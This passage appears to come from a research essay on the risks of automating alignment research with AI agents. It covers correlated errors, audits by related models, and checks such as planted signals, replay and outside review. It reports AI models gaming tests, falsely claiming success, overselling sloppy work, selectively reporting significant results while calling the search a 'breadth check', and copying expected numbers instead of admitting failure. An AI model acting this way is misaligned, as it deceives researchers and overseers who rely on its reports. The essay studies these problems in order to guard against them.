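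None of these accounts describes a published false conclusion about alignment that an agent caused. This is mildly reassuring, but they could include such a case only after someone had caught the error, and some researchers argue that errors by AI agents will be harder to catch than human ones. Anthropic found the refusal only because someone had a rough idea of how fast the work should go. On a task nobody had tried before, three days of slow progress might have looked normal.

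## The argument that errors by AI researchers will be harder to catch

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, make the most detailed version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026. They worry that honest research could look convincing and support a false conclusion. They set aside deliberate sabotage by agents. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would then at least know it had failed.

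### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument relies on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to check, since almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus. Errors are hard to catch on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one may be such a task. Adding reviewers helps little on these tasks if they all share the same bias.

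Alignment research has many of these tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they most want to know. A team can train a model in mathematics and test whether it has improved, but it can't safely give a powerful model the opportunity to turn on its users and wait to see whether it does. It has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about what the powerful model would do. Work that looks well defined also involves judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has discretion over which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario and how to read an ambiguous reply, as Dyson's team did over the value of e.

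Researchers then combine the results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. The estimate should be calibrated, so if assessors give many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming.

Scientists have usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a developer that trusts an over-optimistic assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Correction can be slow, as when Le Noury's team published its reanalysis of Study 329 fourteen years after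 the original article.

This premise is weaker for today's models, because developers release them, see them misbehave and retrain them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that current misalignment is often easy to catch, since models tend to write down what they intend. The premise matters most for a model that could do irreversible harm the first time it got the chance.

### Ten papers and one assumption

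Even if every study is sound, someone can combine their results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all assume the same theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

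0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten papers are wrong if it is. Each paper's overall chance of error can stay at 20%. If q is its chance of error when the theory is true, then

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20, so q ≈ 0.158

and the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158^10 ≈ 0.05

If ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers instead rely on the same theory, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw in it makes them all wrong, the chance rises to about one in twenty, roughly half a million times higher. A reviewer who examined the papers one at a time would notice no difference if each still had a 20% chance of being wrong overall. Comparing them in pairs would reveal little, since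 the correlation between any two papers' errors would be only about 0.21. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 5%.

The 5% is not the probability that the model is scheming, because ten wrong papers would leave the developer without good evidence but the model might still be harmless. The assessment could also go wrong with only three or four bad papers if they were the important ones. In practice nobody would know the 5% figure, and the researchers might not realise that they shared an assumption. They could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would make the links easier to trace, but then the conclusion would depend on the agent's choice.

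### Five reasons and their human precedents

Human researchers also make individual errors and combine evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why such errors may be harder to spot in research done by AIs.

One reason AI researchers' errors would be harder to catch is optimisation for approval. Developers train agents partly on people's judgements of their work, which removes the errors people notice but not the ones they miss. Roth's hospital observers also learned what would pass inspection, but without training on thousands of inspections.

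Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training eliminates those 74, the agent makes 26 errors the next time it does similar work, and the reviewer catches only about 9. The reviewer's success rate has fallen from 74% to 35%, but the number of errors that get through has also fallen, from 26 to 17. Eliminating the caught errors therefore improves the research on its own, though a reviewer who doesn't know that the success rate has fallen will be overconfident. The problem is more serious if training also teaches agents to make bad work look good, because obvious errors then become subtle ones.

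There are signs of this already. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports from experience that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and often seem to try to make sloppy output look good, mostly on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a lead researcher with a new problem usually doesn't know whether it has a solution.

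Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer checking the code for ordinary bugs could easily overlook the name. Astronomers eventually learned to measure the kind of difference that Maskelyne had blamed on Kinnebrook, and people can presumably learn the odd habits of agents in the same way. But developers replace their models every few months, and what reviewers learn about one model may not apply to the next.

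Human assistants could share sources of error too. Maskelyne's computers worked from the same books and could repeat the same misprint. Copies of one model share far more, including their weights and training, and in the immigration experiment two analyses by Codex had more in common than two by human teams. Science has also depended on outsiders who did things differently, such as Hertzsprung, who used Maury's labels after Harvard had dropped them. If a few related models did most alignment research, there would be fewer such outsiders.

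Earlier calculating projects also produced large volumes of work, but that work was easier to check by sampling. De Prony's workers did only a few types of sum, so checking a small share would have shown how reliable the rest were. Research papers vary much more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The number of possible hidden links between papers grows even faster than the number of papers, since ten papers form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

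Finally, a solution for very capable systems may rest on arguments that no human can follow, which was not true in any of the human cases. Study 329 may have been published without its authors checking the statistics themselves, but other people could check them, and eventually did. This reason is the most speculative of the five, because it concerns systems more capable than people at this research.

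Bowkis and colleagues predict, from how developers build agents, that AI errors will be harder to catch than human errors. They offer no experiment that compares how often reviewers catch each kind. The prediction is most convincing for shared errors, because experiments have already found that agents are more similar to one another than people are.

### Reruns, logs and large-scale tests

AI assistants also have advantages over human ones. A lead researcher can give an agent the same task again with different instructions and see whether the results change, as Alizadeh and colleagues did. Maskelyne couldn't test Kinnebrook this way because a night's observations couldn't be repeated.

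In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith proposes huge automated sets of tests that would show how a model behaves in a very wide range of situations and how training changes its behaviour. Human psychologists can't run experiments at that speed or look directly at what happens inside their subjects.

Agents can also leave a much fuller record than people do. Nobody could count the Vienna flashes again, but a computer can save every command an agent runs and every result it gets. The log may not contain the agent's reasons, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that in about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. A tool that reads the model's internal activity found signs of it adapting to the grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The two figures aren't strictly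 comparable, and Anthropic considers some of the cases in the higher one benign, but they suggest that the written reasoning is incomplete.

Large-scale testing has a similar weakness, because a model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, as Roth's observers did. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell tests from real use, the model was right 79% of the time. This result does not show that Opus 4.8 behaves better when tested.

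### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike had defended automated alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which explained OpenAI's strategy at the time. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. If the same is true of alignment research, agents can produce most of it and people can concentrate on checking it.

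His best evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. Leike says the agreement is much higher than the 70–80% among people who rated OpenAI's model outputs, but that is true only of the 94% figure. As with Cannon's star classes, agreement also doesn't show that the committees were judging the right things. Leike concedes that his claim may hold only for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

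He also gives exceptions to the rule. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and a malicious system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers it uses. The human cases add an exception that requires no malice, which is that omissions are hard to notice even when the calculations are easy to check. For example, Miao and colleagues' reviewers never saw the analyses that the agents had passed over.

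Leike's most persuasive point is that the problem isn't unique to AI. If people couldn't evaluate alignment research, a human who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. Bowkis and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that research by AIs is harder to evaluate than research by humans.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith explains why the same paper might deserve more trust if a person wrote it than if an AI did. Reviewers can evaluate the output by reading the paper, or evaluate the process by asking who produced it and how. They often have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to do good research. They usually have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to read its paper more closely.

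People have often judged the process badly, though. Boyle's contemporaries judged it by social rank, and readers of Study 329 had an author list that left out the person who wrote the paper.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some has a clear score, and some works like ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics can prove an idea wrong. The rest is conceptual, and people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, which include much of alignment research, and wants to use the results to learn how to evaluate the third. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce the field's recent results with help from an AI that has never seen them. If they succeeded, the same method might help people judge other research beyond their expertise.

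Researchers could also train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2, as evidence of how it would do at difficulty 3, which nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that success carries over from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 without grading difficulty 3. This is right, but it shows only that the evidence is indirect. An agent that had repeatedly done well on problems slightly harder than those it was trained on would deserve more trust than an untested one, unless it was deliberately misleading its testers.

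Carlsmith agrees with much of the pessimistic case. He thinks a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at that step. Carlsmith also says automation could fail because the AIs are scheming, or because developers give the work too little time and money. He still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

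By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than ever, although nobody had learned to evaluate hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that his team worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. He argues that this may not matter, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, and because an agent only has to be as good as a human researcher, so people will be able to read and understand its work. For now, this is a reasonable answer to the worry about arguments that nobody can follow.

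Two of his other points are less convincing. He suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times, but replication guards against luck, not against a false assumption that every run shares. He also says that judgements of taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time. Choosing a value of e presumably took Dyson's team far less time than measuring the plates, but it largely decided which theory the measurements supported.

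### Who judges the benchmark?

In a direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues say that their project on ten alignment failures is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. They limit this claim to failures that people already know how to measure. The point is fair because many of the benchmarks use fixed scoring rules that an agent can't sway by argument, but someone still has to decide whether the scores measure the right thing.

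The researchers inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark, along with 25 model responses. A sample of 25 examples would expose a badly broken benchmark, but if 5% of the answer key were wrong, the sample would contain none of the errors about 28% of the time.

A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. HarmBench, one of the jailbreak tests, measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores well. In a side experiment, methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the acceptable methods. The researchers could reject those methods because they had thought to test for excessive refusal too.

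The claim that the chosen methods largely preserve general abilities depends on another human decision, the threshold for rejecting a method. The researchers rejected a method only when a drop in ability was clearly larger than chance could explain, in practice roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five.

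If the methods had no real effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The ten runs used only five models, so some comparisons share a starting score and aren't fully independent, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that their test rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

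Even Petri, the simulated-conversation test, isn't fully independent of the Claude agents that devised the methods, because another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote the test conversations and scored the replies. If Claude models share a blind spot about some polite form of deception, the method could leave that deception in place, the test conversations might never provoke it, and Sonnet 4.6 might not penalize it.

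Anthropic relies on related models to assess its new releases as well. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts of its successor, Opus 4.8, for review and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. A variant of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also took part in the automated audit. Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and checked whether the judge scored work higher when it was labelled as Claude's.

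That check tests for favouritism, not shared error. Opus 4.7 could mark Claude's work as strictly as anyone else's and still miss the same errors as Opus 4.8. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, made the assessment more independent, though they reproduced Anthropic's audit on a smaller set of scenarios. Agreement among Claude models is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of tests, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

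Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date, as measured by its automated audit. When the models running such an audit are related to the new model, it can score better either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways that they also overlook.

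## Checks that test an assistant's results

A lead researcher who can't follow every step of a derivation can still test the result. Another person can repeat the work, someone can hide a known answer in the data, or the researcher can rerun the same agent on slightly different data. Each test misses a different kind of error. Repetition, for example, misses any mistake that both people make.

### Two scanners and one roll of film

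From the 1950s, particle physicists used bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which a passing particle leaves a trail of bubbles. Cameras photographed the trails, and laboratories hired scanners, many of them women with no training in physics, to search huge numbers of pictures for the few events that mattered. To estimate how many events the scanners missed, a laboratory could have two of them search the same film separately. As in Geiger's test of people counting flashes, the estimated number of events is the product of the two scanners' totals, divided by the number of events both found. If one scanner finds 90 events and the other finds 80, with 75 in common, the estimate is 90 × 80 / 75 = 96. Together they have found 95 different events, so they have apparently missed only one.

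Like the faintest flashes, events that neither scanner can see don't affect the estimate. If the film also contains 40 events whose tracks point almost straight at the camera, the estimate stays at 96, though the true number is 136.

The estimate also goes wrong when some events are merely hard to see. Suppose each scanner has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 easy events and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. Each scanner finds about 100 events, and about 82 are on both lists (81 easy and one hard). The formula then gives about 122 events instead of 200. A third person could search the film again, but someone with the same training might well overlook the same tracks.

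A lead researcher could use this formula to estimate how many bugs two AI reviewers have left in an agent's code. But the more alike the reviewers are, the fewer remaining bugs it estimates, even if they both miss the same ones. If they find exactly the same bugs, the formula implies that none remain. It would also have estimated no remaining errors for the Almanac's copyists, because their results matched.

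### Hiding a known answer

One way around this is to plant events in the film. If a physicist adds 40 faint events and both scanners miss all of them, the problem is obvious.

The historian Peter Galison has described how physicists at Berkeley used a related test on their own judgement. They plotted their measurements as histograms and looked for a bump, which could mean a new particle. Chance also produces bumps, and a physicist who has spent a year on an experiment may find one very convincing. So they had a computer simulate histograms with no new particle, mixed in the real one, and asked colleagues to pick the histogram with the most striking bump. With 99 simulated histograms, a colleague would pick the real one by chance 1% of the time.

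Like Chadwick's blind recount, this test works because the person judging doesn't know which answer to expect. It fails if the simulated histograms differ from the real one in some other way, for instance by being too smooth at the edges. It also doesn't correct for selection. If a laboratory put 1,000 histograms without new particles through it, about ten would pass.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes, went much further. LIGO has two detectors in the United States, and its partner Virgo has one in Italy. Before they detected any waves, the two collaborations agreed that a few members could secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none, and record what they had done in a sealed envelope. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*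 describes what happened next.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. The analysts knew that it might be a fake, but they had to treat it as real, and they spent months trying to explain it away. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains how they calculated the odds that it was noise. They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's by more than a wave could take to travel between the sites, so any match between the shifted records had to be a coincidence. By trying every possible shift in steps of five seconds, they turned four months of data into the equivalent of 200,000 years. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of signal, they multiplied that rate by six, to about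 one in 7,000 years.

The multiplication by six corrects for repeated testing. LIGO's analysts could make this correction because they had defined the categories themselves, but a lead researcher can't make it without knowing how many tests the assistant ran.

The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and, after a separate committee checked the work, voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video, someone opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was a fake.

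The analysts had found the planted signal, which was the main point, but they had some of the details wrong. They thought two black holes had merged somewhere in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. According to the envelope, a black hole had merged with a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours the analysts discovered that the people who planted the signal had used old software with two bugs: an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right answer. The answer key to a planted test may therefore contain an assistant's mistakes.

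A planted signal is also a poor test of whether a search can find other kinds of signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that its search did not pick out one of two signals planted in an earlier run. The search was for merging stars and the signal was a short burst, so this was not a failure. But planting only signals from merging stars would have revealed nothing about how the search handled bursts.

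One planted signal also can't measure how often a search succeeds. To measure that, Abadie and colleagues used a computer to add large numbers of simulated signals with random masses, distances and positions, and counted how many the search recovered. This told them how far away the search could detect a merger, so although no signals were left once they had removed the planted one, they could still put an upper limit on how common mergers are.

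*Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, describes the full exercise, with a draft paper and a vote, as extreme in the effort and time it took. Planting errors in an agent's work to test its reviewers should take far less of both. If a lead researcher plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 15, they seem to catch about 75%. If they also find 30 real errors, there were probably about 40, so about ten remain. More will remain if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones, which seems likely, since people find it easier to invent obvious mistakes. An AI reviewer might also recognise a planted error as a test and look harder than usual.

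### Running the agent again

Replay requires only access to the original data and the agent, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The fullest account is *Inference after coding agents*, published in November 2026 by the economists Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich.

They first measured how much agents select among possible analyses. They simulated a trial of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after six and twelve months. They asked an agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. They repeated this on about 100 simulated datasets. An analysis chosen in advance would come out significant about 5% of the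 time.

| Agent | Share of runs reporting a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The agents could test 18 outcomes, counting both follow-ups. Testing each once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, and less often if they overlapped. The higher figures in the table therefore suggest that the agents also tried different subgroups or regressions.

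The request was not dishonest. It required the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, and a researcher looking for an idea to test next might reasonably ask for something compelling. But taking the p-value at face value would be a mistake.

To correct it, suppose that the programme has no effect and the agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. The lead researcher needs to know how often a p-value that low would turn up on the datasets where the agent would report this particular analysis. Call the event that it does so Q. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one thing given another to the reverse, gives

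P(p ≤ u | Q) = P(p ≤ u) × P(Q | p ≤ u) / P(Q)

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is u or lower with probability u. So

corrected p = λ × u, where λ = P(Q | p ≤ u) / P(Q)

The multiplier λ is how often the agent reports the analysis when the result is at least this good, divided by how often it reports the analysis overall. If the agent would have reported the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If a result at least this good makes the agent twice as likely to report the analysis as it is overall, the p-value doubles.

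Nobody can work out λ from the agent's instructions, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate it by experiment. They run the agent's code on many random subsets of the original data and sort the subsets by whether the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the one reported. Then they give each subset, with the original request, to a copy of the agent that has no memory of the first run, and count how often these copies choose the same analysis as the original agent.

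They tried this on the immigration data, asking GPT-6-Luna for its most compelling finding on behalf of an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). The model had run the same regression on six survey questions and picked the one with the clearest result, but it described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Fresh copies of the model chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsets where it gave a favorable result (15.8%) and on 32 of 500 where it didn't (6.4%).

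Correcting for this selective reporting raises the p-value from 0.0123 to about 0.03, which is 2.42 times the original. In 10,000 datasets with no real effect, the analysis would give a p-value of 0.0123 or less on about 123, and the agent would report the analysis on 15.8% of those, or about 19. It would also report the analysis on 6.4% of the other 9,877, or about 632. Of the roughly 651 datasets on which it reports the analysis, 19 would therefore have a p-value that low, and this 3% share is the corrected p-value.

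That result is still below 0.05. If the original p-value had been 0.03, the same multiplier would have raised it to 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073, and the finding would no longer have counted as significant.

### How well replay works

The correction worked as intended in the researchers' tests. On the simulated employment data, it cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also took data from three published studies and either shuffled the record of who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received, so any effect the agent found had to be false. On these data, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. The corrected rates represent five cases out of 99 and six out of 102, so the true rate could easily be twice as high, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

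In the employment data, the median multiplier was about 19 where the researchers could estimate one. With that multiplier, a reported p-value must be below about 0.0026 to remain significant, which is close to the threshold for the best of twenty independent tests.

Replay also makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers gave the programme a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test chosen in advance found it 79% of the time, while the replay test rejected the agent's null hypothesis 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. A lead researcher who already knows what to test should therefore specify it before the agent sees the data. Replay is more useful when the researcher wants the agent to explore.

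Agents sometimes offer to correct their own results, which would take much less work than replay. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to allow for them. Replay gave 0.053. The agent's count was a poor guide because it depended on how the search happened to go, ranging from 6 to 194 on subsets of the same data. In the employment simulations, several agents corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in their reports, but only 7% to 25% of those reports gave the corrected figure in the opening. A lead researcher who skimmed the reports would mostly have seen the uncorrected figure.

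The same paper retests the finding by Miao and colleagues that agents assigned opposing views on immigration reach opposing results. The gap appeared again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they had used. It disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and no agent reported a significant result that favored its assigned opinion. An assigned opinion therefore doesn't seem to bias these newer models' results. But GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets with no real effect, so a lead researcher who had tested it only for political bias would have overestimated its reliability.

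Replay works only if the agent behaves on a subset of the data much as it does on all of it, and chooses the same analysis often enough to produce an estimate. In 19 of the 99 employment datasets, no fresh copy of the agent chose the original analysis, so there was no estimate. Replay also assumes that the request never changed. If a lead researcher looks at a first result, asks for something clearer and gets it, the researcher has done part of the selection, and replay can't repeat that part because a person can't be reset.

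The most important gap, though, is that λ measures only whether the choice of analysis depends on the result. Suppose an agent always ignores the fact that everyone in a country shares the same immigration figure. Its p-values will usually be far too low, but it makes the same mistake whatever the data look like, so λ is 1 and replay does not change the p-value. The method assumes that the agent's code is correct and that its description of the analysis is honest.

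Cost is another obstacle for alignment research. Replaying a short data analysis several hundred times is affordable, but Chen and colleagues' agents each spent up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour, looking for ways to fix an alignment failure. Replaying one of these searches 240 times, the smaller number in the employment simulations, could cost about $46,000. Testing the winning method on benchmarks that the agents never saw is much cheaper.

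### Asking an outsider

Le Noury's team reanalysed Study 329 fourteen years after the original article. In 2005, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, had tried to get outside analysis done before publication. It would not publish a company-funded trial analysed only by the company's own statisticians until an academic statistician had independently analysed the data.

Elizabeth Wager and colleagues later found that *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials after introducing the rule. This shows that the rule lost the journal some trials, but not that it improved the analyses. Companies with weak results may have stayed away, which was presumably part of the aim, but companies with good results may also have gone elsewhere to avoid the delay and expense. Counting published trials can't distinguish between these two groups. Trials that moved to another journal also escaped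 the check, so a rule like this works best if every journal adopts it.

AI developers have begun to let outsiders review some of their safety claims. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

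METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the employee survey would be weak support for the claim that the risk is very low, even if everyone had answered "unlikely". The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

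At first, five of the 16 participants gave a different answer from the rest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

This is one-sided checking, which leaves errors in only one direction. Some of the five had probably misread the question, as Anthropic said, but some of the other eleven might have misread it too, and Anthropic wouldn't find that out by asking only about the alarming answers. METR considered the follow-up a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the survey's wording, which asked about capabilities "we don't expect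 to see".

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The Risk Report seems to have reached the right conclusion by a weak argument, and the same argument might lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

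The miscounted answer shows what outside review can add, because readers of the published document could not have found it. But METR depended on Anthropic for the information. It did not rerun the survey or question the employees, whereas Le Noury's team had gone back to the patients' records. METR's agreement with Anthropic also let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, made no redactions, and let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact material but not veto publication.

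METR had a similar experience when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research or other work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed privately that there were methodological problems in an experiment testing whether the model could carry out a hidden task without being noticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions make sense, because an error that makes a model look more dangerous is still evidence about how carefully the work was done.

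Outside review also takes time. METR began its official review of the February document on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about three months after the model went on sale. The August 2026 Risk Report had no outside review of this kind. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has the authority to request one but had not.

### Letting an agent check the paper

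An AI agent can repeat a published analysis in much less time than a human reviewer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them for 221 specific results. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right and reproduced every requested result for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the results right, partly because it often failed to get old code running.

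Ten of the tasks were impossible because some data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the published paper included. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the paper helped the agents navigate the files, but accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and to 90% for Codex.

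Each agent attempted those ten tasks three times, so Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in three. The researchers think that the agents copied the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. No one had pressed them to confirm anything. (The researchers also found that subtle changes in the wording of a request could push agents to search for analyses that matched the published results, but the drop on the impossible tasks came from supplying the paper.)

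This error is especially serious in a check, because a lead researcher who asks an agent to reproduce a result wants to know when it can't be reproduced, and the agent instead reports a perfect match. Average accuracy hides the problem, because Claude Code's rose from 93.4% to 94.5% when the paper was included. Blinding is an easy remedy. The lead researcher can give the checking agent the data, the code and the question, and withhold the published answer until it has finished.

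The benchmark also can't show how often an agent would notice that a published number was wrong. Apart from the ten impossible tasks, it includes only results that came out the same when the researchers ran the code three times by hand. This was a sensible way to avoid blaming the agents for broken code.

Even a perfect reproduction repeats the choices made in the original analysis. An agent with the data and code behind the 2001 article on Study 329 could confirm the significant difference the article reported. It would find that the protocol had named a different outcome only if somebody gave it the protocol and asked it to compare the protocol with the article.

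### What a proof can guarantee

For some computer code, a lead researcher can use formal verification to get stronger evidence than a second opinion. Someone writes a precise statement of what a program should do and a mathematical proof that it does so. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step. The proof's author, whether a person or an AI agent, doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A proof can also cover every possible input, rather than only the ones tried in an ordinary test.

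Writing such proofs is slow work for people. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI agents that can write proofs could make the method practical for much more software.

The guarantee covers only the proved statement. For example, an agent might prove that a program can't crash with a memory error if the input is no larger than a set size. The proof wouldn't apply to larger inputs, and it wouldn't show that the program gives the right answers.

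A statement can also leave out something the researcher needs. Suppose a lead researcher wants a program that sorts a list of test scores, and asks an agent to prove that the output is always in increasing order. A program that throws away the scores and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The researcher also needed to require that the output contain the same scores as the input. The proof checker can't detect the missing requirement, because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement it was given.

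With a sorting program, most people would spot the omission quickly. Defining what it means for a model not to deceive its users is much harder, and nobody has a mathematical definition that covers every case. Formal proof is therefore most useful for the parts of alignment research that are already precise. An agent could prove that its code averages the scores correctly, or that the code never drops a failed run from the total. Such proofs would rule out many ordinary errors, including some that reviewers miss. But a proof of Dyson's arithmetic would have shown only which deflection follows from each value of e, not which value of e was right.

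## Records of how a result was derived

Readers know that Dyson's team had a choice only because their 1920 paper printed the result for both values of e. To find such choices, readers need a provenance record, which lists who or what produced each step, from which inputs, and after what earlier attempts. Scientists have kept partial records of this kind for centuries, and the gaps in them suggest what a record of an AI agent's work should include.

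### Forms with numbers and names

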